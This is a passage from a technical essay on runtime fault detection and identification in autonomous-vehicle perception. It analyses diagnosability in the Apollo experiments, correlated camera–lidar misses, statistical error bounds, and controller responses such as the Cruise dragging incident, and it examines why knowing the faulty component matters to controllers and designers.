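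This gain is smaller than it seems, because each node in the stacked graph is a module at one instant, so a module that stays faulty for all three instants counts as three faults. The guarantee covers three brief glitches or one module that stays faulty throughout, but not two such modules, which would count as six faults. For lasting faults, such as a detector's blind spot, the limit is still one module.

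The tests across time also need assumptions about what can change between two instants. Antonante and colleagues use physical limits. A car moves continuously, so consecutive position estimates should be close together, and its brakes have limited power, so its measured acceleration should stay within bounds. These tests are suited to detecting sudden jumps but can miss slow drift. If a satellite position drifts by 5 centimetres per reading, every pair of consecutive readings looks plausible, and the estimate can end up metres away from the car. At some point in the drift, an acceptable reading and a faulty one must have passed a test together, which the theory does not allow. Tests that compare obstacles must also predict where each obstacle has moved. The Apollo tests assumed constant speed between detections, and used a typical speed for the obstacle's class if a sensor did not supply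 a velocity.

In theory, stacking can never lower diagnosability. But when Antonante and colleagues stacked two moments in the Apollo experiment, the identification accuracy of the smallest-explanation method fell from 91.06% to 89.26%. The two figures come from different test samples, so the drop may not be meaningful. Still, stacking could lower accuracy because the method must attribute every failed test to a fault, and each added test is another chance for a false alarm to cause a wrong identification.

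### The Apollo values of 5, 3 and 0

The monitor compares the lists from the camera-based and lidar-based detectors, rather than having one detector test the other as one processor can test another, and it counts a disagreement equally against both. Thulasiraman and Su's *Diagnosis in a Network of Processors* describes an equivalent model for computers, called the "comparison model". In this model, a fault-free unit and a faulty one always disagree, while two faulty units may or may not.

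For a test with two failure modes in its scope, this is the Weak-OR introduced earlier, which is unreliable only when both are active. The OR is reliable even then. The Weaker-OR is reliable only when neither is active, in which case it returns PASS.

Antonante and colleagues report that the diagnosability of the Apollo graph is 5, 3 or 0, depending on which model the tests follow. The graph is small enough to work out why by hand:

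| Test model | Diagnosability | Smallest case that the tests cannot resolve |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 5 | Three of the four lists omit a pedestrian. All six misdetection tests fail, whichever list is right. |
| Weak-OR | 3 | Two lists include a pedestrian and two do not. She may be real or a ghost. |
| Weaker-OR | 0 | One list omits a pedestrian and every test passes, as if nothing were wrong. |

These diagnosability values count the failure modes of modules and their outputs together. A wrong object list always comes with a failed module, so it accounts for at least two failure modes. A diagnosability of 5 therefore covers at most two faulty modules, and a diagnosability of 3 covers only one. Even a single faulty module can exceed the limit of 3. For example, if the camera list omits a pedestrian, misplaces a van and labels a bicycle as a car, it has three active failure modes, and the camera-based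 detector adds a fourth.

The values of 5 and 3 also depend on the rule that a module fails exactly when its output is wrong. If a module could fail while its output stayed correct, no test would detect the failure, and the diagnosability would be 0 under every model.

An error that spreads between modules counts as several faults, so it quickly uses up the number that can be identified at once. Suppose the lidar list contains a ghost pedestrian and sensor fusion keeps it. That one mistake makes two lists wrong, and two modules count as faulty, for a total of four active failure modes. Under the Weak-OR, the test results could be the same if the pedestrian were real and the camera and radar had both missed her.

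Nine of the eighteen tests compare a detector's list with the fused list. The theory treats the fused list as a fourth independent source, even though fusion builds it from the other three lists. Without those nine tests, the diagnosability would fall from 5 to 3 under the OR model but stay at 3 under the Weak-OR model, which is the more realistic of the two.

The monitor is guaranteed to detect up to seven active failure modes, but to identify only up to three. The detection limit is seven because, under the Weak-OR, at least one test fails unless all four lists share the same kind of fault, which takes at least eight active failure modes. Thulasiraman and Su describe a similar compromise for computers, called safe diagnosis, which locates up to t faulty units and detects a larger number.

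In the experiment, the method that looked for the smallest explanation assumed Weaker-OR tests, so the theorem did not guarantee that it would identify even one fault correctly. Its measured accuracy is still valid. As Antonante and colleagues point out, exceeding the limit does not mean the monitor will be wrong. Diagnosability describes the worst case, so a value of 0 means only that all the tests could pass when a list is wrong, even if that rarely happens.

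The theory was also tested on a randomly generated 4-diagnosable graph with ten independent failure modes and Weak-OR tests. The method made no mistakes when fewer than four failure modes were active. This confirms the mathematics, but the tests were constructed to follow the Weak-OR. Real comparisons don't always follow it, because a missed object and a ghost object in one list can cancel out, and two lists that are both within tolerance can still fail a position test.

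*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) also criticizes an earlier version of the method for relying heavily on a correct model, as other graph-based techniques do. This seems fair, because a designer can raise the calculated diagnosability from 0 to 5 by assuming better tests, without changing any software in the car.

### Two detectors that miss the same object

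A common-cause fault is a single condition that makes several modules wrong at the same time, often in the same way. For example, fog can scatter a lidar's light and blur a camera's image. If both detectors then miss a pedestrian, the misdetection test passes.

Diagnosability is based on the number of faults and does not account for how likely they are to occur together. A guarantee for one faulty module would be reassuring if two faults at once were extremely rare, but less so if one fault tends to accompany another. Over the few metres where the deer was missing from both the camera and lidar lists, at least four failure modes were active, more than the Weak-OR guarantee covers. The OR guarantee, which covers up to five, did not apply either, because the camera–lidar test passed when an OR test would have failed.

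Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data on how often this happens. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded drives from nuScenes and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The table gives the miss rates in per cent. The last column is the product of the two detectors' miss rates, which is the share of objects both would be expected to miss if they failed independently.

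| Distance from the car | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6 | 39.8 | 31.2 | 21.3 |
| 0–10 m | 18.7 | 15.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 13.2 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 | 42.9 | 35.2 | 26.6 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 | 62.1 | 58.3 | 47.9 |

Across all distances, the camera-based and lidar-based detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent. This is partly because far objects are hard for both to detect, but it is also true within every distance band. Within 10 metres, the lidar-based detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera-based detector had missed, compared with 13% of those that the camera-based detector had found.

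For a monitor that compares camera and lidar object lists, the number of objects that both detectors missed matters more, because the comparison cannot reveal them even with perfect matching and no false alarms. Of the objects that at least one detector missed, both missed half overall and 18% of those within 10 metres.

The rates would be different in another car. Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed unless a detected box overlapped the true one sufficiently, so some of the objects they counted as missed were detected, but with badly placed boxes. They also included distant and partly hidden objects that the Apollo tests might have filtered out, and their results depend on the pair of detectors. Still, the data are hard to reconcile with independent failures. They found that both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians who returned few laser points.

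Their study did not include radar. Radar should help in fog and darkness, but it may still make the same mistakes as other sensors, even though it works on different physics. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that detection algorithms sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, which makes it more likely that radar and lidar miss the same object. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that neural networks cannot be assumed to be independent, even when they use different data, though its experiments do not directly cover sensors as different as a camera, a lidar and a radar. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work on sensor faults had paid little attention to compound faults, so it may be some time before there are good figures for all three sensors.

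The Noisy-OR model assigns a very low probability to two wrong lists agreeing, so it can badly underestimate the chance that both are wrong after a PASS. For example, suppose only the camera and lidar cover a spot and, with the same illustrative values as before, each list is independently wrong 5% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is 0.25% before the test. In the model, a PASS lowers it to 0.003%.

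Now suppose that each list is still wrong 5% of the time, but the lidar list is wrong in 20% of the cases where the camera list is, and two wrong lists pass the test 90% of the time. The chance that both are wrong is 1% before the test and 1.07% after a PASS, so passing barely changes the probability of a joint miss. The first model gives a probability about 350 times lower. A car that relied on that model would assign high confidence to its lists even when neither contains the pedestrian.

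A designer could add a prior relation between the camera and lidar misdetections to the factor graph, and replace the Noisy-OR with a table that lets two wrong lists agree. Estimating this relation requires data in which both sensors observe the same objects. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes the general point that separate records for each variable in a probability model are not enough to estimate how one depends on another.

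Some common causes lie outside the detectors. Apollo places every obstacle in a shared map frame, using the car's estimate of its own position. If that estimate is 3 metres off, all four lists may be shifted by the same 3 metres. Every comparison between them would pass, although every position would be wrong under the 2.5-metre rule. The Apollo graph has no node for the car's own position, so even a perfect inference method could not identify the cause. A comparison with the map or with an independent position estimate might identify it.

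### A bound on the average number of mistakes

With probabilistic tests, almost any set of faults can produce almost any syndrome, so diagnosability in the strict sense is usually 0. Antonante and colleagues therefore also give a statistical guarantee. It limits the average number of entries of the fault vector that a monitor gets wrong at one moment:

expected mistakes ≤ measured mistakes + N × √( ln(2/δ) / (2W) ).

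Here N is the number of failure modes, W is the number of labelled samples and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average.

For the Apollo test set, N = 16 and W = 165. At 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and the added term is

16 × √( ln(40) / 330 ) ≈ 1.7.

The factor graph made 177 mistakes in 165 samples, or about 1.1 per sample, so its true average should be below about 2.8. For the twelve output entries alone, the measured average is 0.39 and the upper bound is 1.66. A monitor that never reported a fault would have averaged 0.88 mistakes on the same outputs. The bound is too loose to establish that the factor graph does better than such a monitor, although the measured averages suggest that it does.

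Antonante and colleagues state that, with high probability, most of their methods should make less than one mistake. For the outputs, 165 samples cannot support that, since the added term alone is 1.27 at 95% confidence. They may have used more data, since they say the bound tightens as the *training* dataset grows. If they did use training samples, the bound would not hold for a factor graph or a neural network fitted to those same samples, because this form of the inequality requires the method to be chosen before anyone looks at the samples.

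They also claim that the bound guarantees, with probability p, that the monitor will make at most γ mistakes at any given moment. This does not follow from a bound on the average. A monitor that makes no mistakes 90% of the time and ten mistakes the other 10% averages one mistake. Given enough samples, their formula would guarantee at most two mistakes almost all the time, but this monitor would make more than two 10% of the time, and for a car those moments matter more than the average.

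The assumption that samples are independent is the most doubtful part, because successive Apollo samples often record the same incident. *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems* (2020) notes that its fault measures are not independent from one time step to the next, because the system tracks objects over time, so it analyses averages over intervals instead. For a similar reason, Cao and colleagues kept whole scenes together when they split their data into training and test sets.

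If each of the ten scenarios counted as one independent sample, W would be 10 and the added term would rise from 1.7 to 6.9 mistakes out of a possible 16. That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers varied the weather and time of day within each scenario. The real figure should be between the two, but nobody can calculate it from the published results.

About 47,000 independent samples would reduce the added term to 0.1 at the same confidence. The samples would also have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive, because the bound applies only to the distribution that produced them. The ten scenarios were designed to be difficult, which is useful for provoking faults, but they are not a random sample of ordinary traffic.

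## Why a vehicle controller needs to know which component is wrong

An alarm helps a moving car only if the car responds to it. Ferreira and colleagues describe fault tolerance as error detection plus recovery. The vehicle controller, here meaning the software that responds to alarms, has to choose the recovery action, often within seconds.

Antonante and colleagues argue that identifying a fault helps the controller choose a response, because faults differ in severity and so may call for different responses. However, identification helps only when the best response to one fault is a bad response to another. If an emergency stop were the best response to every fault, identifying the fault would not help the controller, however much the faults differed in severity.

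Suppose the lidar list includes a pedestrian in the road and the camera list doesn't. A test that compares the two lists fails whether the camera-based detector missed her or the lidar-based detector reported a pedestrian who isn't there. In the first case, the car has to brake, and it can take her position from the lidar list. In the second, it should drive on, because braking hard could cause a rear-end collision.

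### Six responses and what each requires

| Response | What the controller has to know |
|---|---|
| Ignore one source | Which output is wrong, and whether the other sensors cover the same area |
| Slow down | That something is wrong, and how far ahead the remaining outputs are reliable |
| Restrict the route | Which conditions bring on the fault, such as darkness or rain, and how long it is likely to last |
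| Pull over | Where the car is, which lane it is in, and whether the space around and underneath it is clear |
| Stop at once | That something is wrong, and whether the traffic behind can stop too |
| Call for remote help | Which sensor images the remote operator can trust, and whether the car can safely wait |

Stopping at once requires the least knowledge of the fault, so it is the natural response to an unexplained alarm. Pulling over requires more knowledge because the car has to keep driving on perception that may be wrong, even though it may look more cautious than stopping in a traffic lane.

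A controller can also combine responses. The Apollo monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds. In that time a car covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h but only 2.5 metres at 30 km/h, so slowing down lets the monitor run more tests before the car reaches the place where the lists disagree.

### Wrong outputs matter more than wrong modules

The controller plans from the lists of objects that the perception system outputs. Once the camera list is identified as wrong, the controller can drop it and plan from the lidar and radar lists. This response is the same whether the neural network received an unfamiliar image or dirt covered the lens, and there is no time to find out which while the car is moving. Similarly, if only the fused list is wrong, the controller can go back to the detectors' lists, whatever caused fusion to fail.

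The cause of a fault matters when the controller makes longer-term decisions, such as whether to finish the trip. Glare may end when the car turns a corner, while a cracked lens stays cracked until someone replaces it.

Knowing the cause of a fault can also help the controller judge outputs that no test covers. In a car that used one camera to detect both obstacles and traffic lights, a dirty lens would make the traffic-light readings suspect too, but a blind spot in the obstacle-detection network would not. The simulated car in the Apollo experiments had a separate telephoto camera for traffic lights, so dirt on the main camera would not have affected its view of them.

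### A decision with invented costs

Suppose an alarm means that either the camera list (probability 0.7) or the lidar list (probability 0.3) is wrong. The controller can slow down and ignore the camera, or stop. The penalties below are invented and combine danger with inconvenience.

| Response | Cost if the camera is at fault | Cost if the lidar is at fault | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down and ignore the camera | 1 | 20 | 6.7 |
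| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choose after perfect identification | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |

Ignoring the camera is cheap if the camera is at fault. If the lidar is at fault, it is very expensive, because the car has discarded a correct list and kept a wrong one. With only the alarm to go on, the controller should stop, at an expected cost of 5. If it always knew which list was wrong, it would ignore the camera 70% of the time and stop the other 30%, which reduces the expected cost to

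0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2.

Real identification is imperfect. Let a be the probability that the monitor names the right list, and suppose it is the same for both faults. If the controller always follows the monitor, the expected cost is

0.7 × [a × 1 + (1 − a) × 5] + 0.3 × [a × 5 + (1 − a) × 20] = 9.5 − 7.3a.

A controller that follows the monitor does better than one that stops at every alarm only if the monitor's accuracy, a, is greater than 4.5 / 7.3, or about 62%. Following the monitor has a cost of 3.66 at 80% accuracy and 5.85 at 50%, compared with 5 for stopping at every alarm.

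The 62% threshold assumes that the monitor identifies both faults equally well. This matters because the two possible mistakes have very different penalties. Mistaking a camera fault for a lidar fault makes the car stop needlessly, which adds 4 to the penalty, while the reverse mistake adds 15. The ranked baseline from the Apollo experiment always identifies the camera as faulty when the camera and lidar lists disagree. In this example it would be right 70% of the time, but following it would give an average penalty of 6.7, which is higher than the penalty for stopping every time.

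The controller therefore needs more than the most probable diagnosis. Before the monitor provides any further evidence, the camera is already the component most likely to be faulty, at 70%, but ignoring it is only worthwhile if that probability exceeds 15/19, or about 79%. A monitor should report its probabilities as well as its best guess, and those probabilities have to be roughly right. As noted earlier, training the Apollo factor graph did not ensure that.

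The identification accuracies from the Apollo experiment count every entry of the fault vector, so they are not comparable with the 62% here. Antonante and colleagues do not report the relevant figure, which is how often the monitor identifies the right list when two lists disagree.

### Braking for the deer

The run with the deer gives an idea of how much time a controller might have. The monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision and correctly reported a misdetection in the camera list. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second before it hit the deer. At its maximum deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it could have stopped within about 6 metres in 1.4 seconds, which would have left almost six seconds to spare.

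Antonante and colleagues then ran the scenario ten times at different times of day and in different weather, including fog and rain. The average time between alarm and collision was 7.54 seconds, and the car needed 1.03 seconds to stop from its average speed of 6.16 metres per second. There were no false alarms. Identification accuracy averaged 93.75%, or one wrong entry out of sixteen.

These margins are calculated, since the car evidently did not act on the alarm. They leave out the time a controller would take to decide and the brakes to respond, but neither should take close to six seconds.

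The gap in the alarm, when the deer was outside the radar's view and both other detectors missed it, is a problem only for some controllers. A car that braked fully at the first alarm would have stopped long before the gap, but one that only slowed down, and returned to normal speed as soon as the alarm cleared, would have accelerated towards the deer. The car travelled only a few metres during the gap, so a controller could avoid this by continuing its response for a second or two after an alarm ends.

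Detection alone would have been enough in this experiment, because a controller that braked at any alarm would have avoided the deer without knowing that the camera list was at fault. If the radar had instead reported an object that wasn't there, identifying the radar as the faulty component could have prevented an unnecessary stop. But every run included a real deer, so the experiment could not measure how many needless stops identification would prevent.

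### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

The technical evidence comes mainly from the engineering consultancy Exponent's analysis, which was part of Cruise's own investigation. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2024) notes that the analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, covers the company's disclosures and defers to engineers on the safety of its vehicles. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into a single timeline, but recommends assuming that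 both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.0 s | The software stops tracking the pedestrian, though it still classifies her correctly now and then until −0.3 s |
| −0.25 s | The software detects occupied space ahead and sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, and the collision detection system classifies the impact as a side impact |
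| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off to pull over |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car to a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres |

The car's response depended on how it classified the collision. Cruise explained in a recall document published by NHTSA that after a collision its cars would either pull over or stay where they were, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Exponent found that the car pulled over because it had classified the impact as a side collision, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

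Two other errors contributed, according to Reuters' *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* (2024). The car failed to detect the woman's location and was wrong about its own. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not register this. Pulling over depends on knowing both locations more than any other response does.

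The case is relevant because the car misclassified an event and its controller chose between responses based on that wrong diagnosis. It was not strictly a failure of fault identification, since as far as the public record shows, no monitor was checking which perception output was wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman treats the case as one of functional insufficiency.

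In the timeline, the car made two sound decisions from coarse information and one unsound decision from a specific diagnosis. It braked before the impact because something occupied the space ahead, and the software presumed that it might be a vulnerable road user without having to classify it. Braking was right, although it came too late to avoid her. The decision to pull over relied on a detailed diagnosis and made her injuries much worse. The final stop relied only on an anomaly in the car's motion. The software did not recognise that a person was trapped, but the stop may have prevented the car from dragging her up to 30 metres.

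The collision therefore does little to show that a controller needs to identify the faulty component, but it is strong evidence that a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. It corresponds to the penalty of 20 in the worked example. It would have been better for the car to stay where it was than to act on a diagnosis without good evidence behind it.

A perception monitor might have given the Cruise car's controller a reason to distrust its perception system. The car had been tracking a pedestrian seconds earlier, and she had disappeared from its tracking without walking away. A test that carried her last position forward could have detected that a person was missing from the tracked objects. Her feet and lower legs were also visible to the left side camera throughout. Even then, the controller would not have needed to know which detector had lost her. The car waited a twentieth of a second,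 whereas Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath.

The response to a later collision involving Waymo, another robotaxi company, followed that order. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car hit a student in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The comparison is limited because the student got up and walked away, so nobody was under the car.

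### Why not always stop?

Since stopping requires so little information, a designer might omit identification and have the car stop at every alarm. In the worked example, this would be right if the loss from stopping were 1 or less. Stopping would then be at least as good as ignoring the camera even when the camera was at fault, so identification would be worth nothing. As the loss from stopping rises to 6.7, the value of perfect identification rises to about 4. It then falls, reaching zero at a loss of 20, when even a lidar fault would not justify stopping. The case for stopping at every alarm is therefore strongest for a slow vehicle on a quiet street.

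Elsewhere, stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops in front of a fire station may delay an ambulance. When a vehicle cannot continue its trip safely, it seeks a stopped state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, the standard behind the term requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it. The Cruise car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition when it dragged the pedestrian. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged a design that moved out of the lane so quickly.

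Frequent alarms are a further problem. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) argue that perception failures are too common for a car to respond to each one with a safety manoeuvre. They created 100 simulated scenarios, each with at least one perception failure, and only 24 led to a collision. A car that stopped at every failure would have stopped unnecessarily in most of the other 76. The scenarios were designed by hand, so these proportions are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but they do show that many failures have no serious consequence. False alarms would cause further unnecessary stops, and a car that stopped at every alarm from the TRIM monitor, set to catch nearly all misses, would hardly move.

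Intervening more often does not always help, even when there is a fault. When Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands into simulated drives, the filter that intervened most often replaced about 50 commands per run with a fallback action, and 40% of its runs succeeded. Their own monitor intervened about five times per run, and 73% of its runs succeeded. The filter checked only for local driving hazards, so it intervened often without correcting the faulty commands. Its interventions were also mostly milder than a full stop, so the comparison is stronger evidence for choosing interventions well than against stopping.

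### Why not estimate the danger directly?

A vehicle controller needs to know which component is wrong even if it can calculate how dangerous the situation is. The best argument for this is how the calculation works in the method Antonante and colleagues developed in 2023.

The monitor first identifies the active failure modes, then uses them to construct a plausible scene, which is a corrected version of what the car perceives. For example, if the radar list has an obstacle that the camera list lacks, and the monitor identifies the camera as faulty, the plausible scene includes the obstacle. Finally, the monitor predicts many possible futures for both scenes, assuming the car follows its current plan, and compares how dangerous the two sets of futures are.

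Let A be the danger of a predicted future in the perceived scene, measured for example by the time to a collision, and let B be the danger of one in the plausible scene. The relative scenario risk is

R = Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

the probability that the danger exceeds a threshold θ in the plausible scene when it does not in the perceived one. The threshold adapts to the situation: it is the level that a share p of the perceived futures stay below. A manoeuvre that looks dangerous even with correct perception raises the threshold and does not trigger an alarm by itself. This keeps the alarm specific to danger that the perception failure has hidden.

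The monitor samples the futures of the two scenes separately, so it cannot tell which ones belong together. It therefore uses a lower bound that holds however A and B are related:

R ≥ 1 − min(p, v) / p,

where v is the share of plausible futures that stay below the threshold. Suppose p is 0.95. If only 4% of the plausible futures stay below the threshold, R is at least 0.96, and the monitor raises an alarm because this exceeds its limit of 0.9. If half of them do, the bound is only 0.47 and there is no alarm. That seems a high bar for a missing pedestrian, although the share of dangerous futures should rise as the car approaches her.

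With the best settings, the method raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 scenarios that ended in a collision and in 5 of the 76 that did not. The average warning time was 4.72 seconds. A rival method, which assumed that other road users might steer towards a collision, raised an alarm in 23 of the 24 collision scenarios. But its published scores imply that it also did so in about 71 of the 76 scenarios without one, so it was barely better than an alarm that is always on.

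The best settings used p = 0.99, where the printed formulas offer no guarantee. The formulas allow for sampling error, which is 0.039 for 1,000 samples at 90% confidence. With an error that large, the samples cannot establish a level that 99% of futures stay below, so a monitor that followed the formulas would never raise an alarm. Avoiding this would take about 15,000 samples. The software presumably handles the case in some other way, so the detection results may well be sound even without the guarantee. At p = 0.95 the guarantee applies, and the method caught 96% of the collisions, with 68% of its alarms correct.

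This way of estimating danger depends on correctly identifying the faulty component. If the monitor wrongly identifies the radar as faulty, the plausible scene has no obstacle and the calculated risk is low, however good the rest of the method is. The experiments did not test this. Antonante and colleagues built each plausible scene from the simulator's ground truth with a little noise added, which amounts to assuming that the monitor had identified the fault correctly. They left combining the method with a real monitor to future work.

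Knowing the fault was not enough either. Another rival method used the same plausible scenes but compared the probability of a collision in the two scenes, and at most 28% of its alarms were correct. Much of the improvement therefore came from how the new method measured risk.

A controller that estimates danger directly could rely less on fault identification by building one scene for each likely explanation of the sensor data. If the camera and radar disagree about whether a pedestrian is present, the controller could plan for a scene with her and a scene without her. If the planned path is safe in both, it can drive on without deciding which sensor is right. In the hardest cases, one scene requires hard braking and the other makes it dangerous. The controller then has to weigh the probability of each scene, and it needs fault identification to estimate those probabilities.

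### A fallback design with several levels

*Connected Dependability Cage* describes an architecture whose response depends on how much the monitors can establish. Several different AI models each produce an object list. If the consistency monitor described earlier finds that a model deviates beyond a threshold derived from hazard analysis, a voter excludes that model's list before fusion. This response is possible only if the deviation has been traced to a specific model.

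When the other monitor finds an object unlike the training data, all of the models may be unreliable, so the design switches to a separate perception path that uses no AI rather than identifying which model is wrong. This path clusters nearby lidar points and fits a simple shape to each cluster, such as a rectangle for a vehicle or a cylinder for a pedestrian. If the car still cannot continue safely, it can make an emergency stop or alert a remote control centre.

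This arrangement seems sensible, since the car gives up more of its abilities as the diagnosis becomes less specific. Its weaknesses are mostly cases of wrong identification. If the voter follows the majority and two models miss the same deer, it will exclude the model that detected the deer. Switching to the fallback path makes sense when the neural networks have failed on an unfamiliar object, but the fallback also depends on the lidar, so switching would be a mistake if fog or a failing laser had caused the problem. A person lying in the road may not fit the expected cylinder. The automatic switch has not been tested, so nobody knows how well the design handles such cases on the road.

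The remote operator also needs to know which component is wrong. The control centre receives camera images and lidar point clouds, and the operator can change the car's driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive it remotely or send someone to the scene. Control returns to the car only after the operator confirms that the problem has been resolved. If the monitor reports only that something is wrong, the operator has to find the fault before confirming that it is gone. The operator may also be searching for it in data from the sensor that failed.

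## Why designers need to know which component is wrong

A designer can spend weeks studying thousands of faults together, unlike a vehicle controller or a remote operator. Antonante and colleagues argue that fault statistics help designers decide which components need more research and development. This is plausible, but it depends on how the designers count the faults and whether the monitor identified them without bias.

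### Frequent faults and serious faults

Suppose a fleet using the four modules from the running example drives 10,000 kilometres, and engineers later find out where every fault began. The numbers are invented.

| Module where the fault began | Faults | Faults that made the fused list wrong | Faults that should have changed the car's manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based detector | 400 | 8 | 1 |
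| Radar-based detector | 250 | 5 | 0 |
| Lidar-based detector | 60 | 12 | 3 |
| Sensor fusion | 10 | 10 | 4 |

Sensor fusion has the fewest faults of any component but the largest number of serious faults. It masks 98% of the camera-based detector's mistakes, but no later module corrects its own. Designers who ranked components by total faults would therefore work on the camera-based detector first and sensor fusion last.

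The last column is closest to what a designer cares about, but it contains only eight events, so the difference between four and three means very little. The first column has plenty of data but mostly counts mistakes that did no harm. A designer would probably use the middle column until the fleet had driven much further.

Engineers counting faults have to distinguish incidents from faulty samples. The Apollo monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, so a pedestrian who is missing from a list for three seconds produces about ten faulty samples but only one incident. Engineers also have to separate the source of an error from its effects. The labelling rule in the Apollo experiment would also count sensor fusion as faulty in the 25 cases where a detector's mistake reached the fused list. Fusion's total would rise from 10 to 35, and engineers might rewrite an algorithm that had mostly worked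 correctly.

Engineers deciding where to put their effort need more than a correct ranking, because some faults take much less work to remove than others. If all four serious fusion faults come from one bad matching rule, a week's work might remove them. If the lidar's three come from three different kinds of unfamiliar object, the engineers may need months of new training data. It therefore helps to count faults by failure mode as well as by module. Engineers can start with the matching rule when the fault is a misassociation, and with the training data when it is an out-of-distribution sample.

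### How much redundancy to build in

If no test covers a module, the monitor will record no faults in it, however often it fails. Designers therefore need to know which parts of the system a monitor can diagnose, and they can work this out before building the car. Antonante and colleagues describe diagnosability (the number of simultaneous faults that the tests are guaranteed to identify) as a quantitative measure of robustness and link it to redundancy.

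The table starts with a spot that only the camera and lidar cover, then adds one source or comparison at a time. The middle column counts wrong lists, leaves out the modules, and assumes that every comparison follows the Weak-OR, so a comparison is unreliable only when both of its lists are wrong. The last column gives the probability that only the camera list is wrong when every comparison with the camera fails and all the others pass. It uses the illustrative probabilities from the earlier factor-graph example.

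| Design | Wrong lists that the tests always identify | Probability that only the camera list is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar, compared with each other | 0 | 24% |
| Add a radar, compared with the camera | 1 | 62% |
| Also compare the radar with the lidar | 1 | 80% |
| Add a fourth independent source, compared with all the others | 1 | 97% |
| Add a fifth | 2 | Over 99% |

The radar makes the largest difference because it can break a tie between the camera and the lidar. Comparing the radar with the lidar as well needs only software and raises the probability from 62% to 80%. A fourth source does not improve the guarantee, since two of the four lists can still disagree with the other two. But it makes the usual diagnosis much more certain, so a designer who looked only at the guarantee would undervalue it.

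These figures assume independent faults. If the third source were a second camera running the same neural network, both cameras might miss the same pedestrian and outvote the lidar. The monitor would then wrongly identify the lidar as faulty, even though the design had an extra sensor.

A designer can sometimes write a test for a single failure mode instead of adding another sensor. Antonante and colleagues give two examples for the system that estimates a car's motion from lidar scans. One test counts the points the software has extracted and returns FAIL if there are too few. The other applies the estimated motion and counts how many points line up between scans, to check for too many outliers. Neither test compares two sensors, so the designer doesn't have to work out which of two sensors is wrong.

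Traffic-light recognition has much less redundancy than obstacle detection. In the simulated car, it had its own telephoto camera. A lidar or radar may detect a traffic light's housing, but it cannot distinguish red from green. If the network reads a red light as green, there is no second reading to compare it with. Comparing successive readings could catch one that flickers between colours, but not a steady misreading.

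A second camera with a separately trained network would expose some of these mistakes, but wouldn't show which camera was wrong. A third source, such as a radio message from the traffic signal, could show that. The car may not need this information, since it can stop if either camera reports red. A false report would only delay the car. But the designer would want to know which network to retrain.

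### Diagnosing faults after the drive

Engineers could record the sensor data and look for the faulty module after the drive, which is in most respects a better way to find causes. A pedestrian who is a few unclear pixels at 60 metres is obvious at 10 metres, so a human labeller can mark her in the earlier images. Engineers can also run neural networks that are too slow for the car, or replace one module's output with the correct answer and replay the rest of the software. If correcting the camera list also corrects the fused list, the error in the camera list was probably the cause.

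A runtime monitor can't do any of this. When an incident is known and well recorded, a designer seems to have little reason to rely on the monitor's diagnosis. The case for runtime records is that most faults are not known incidents, and someone has to choose which recordings to keep and examine.

The amount of driving makes this choice difficult. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in twelve months. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, that is 450,000 hours, or 5.4 billion moments at the Apollo monitor's rate. The companies also report when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern, but drivers can only react to problems they notice.

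Suppose a certain fault occurs in one of every million ten-second clips, and labellers have time to review 10,000. If they choose the clips at random, they have about a 1% chance of finding an example. Now suppose that a monitor flags 1% of all clips and catches 67% of those that contain the fault. If the labellers review the 10,000 clips it flags in a million, they should find 0.67 examples on average. The gain is

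share of faults caught / share of clips flagged = 0.67 / 0.01 = 67.

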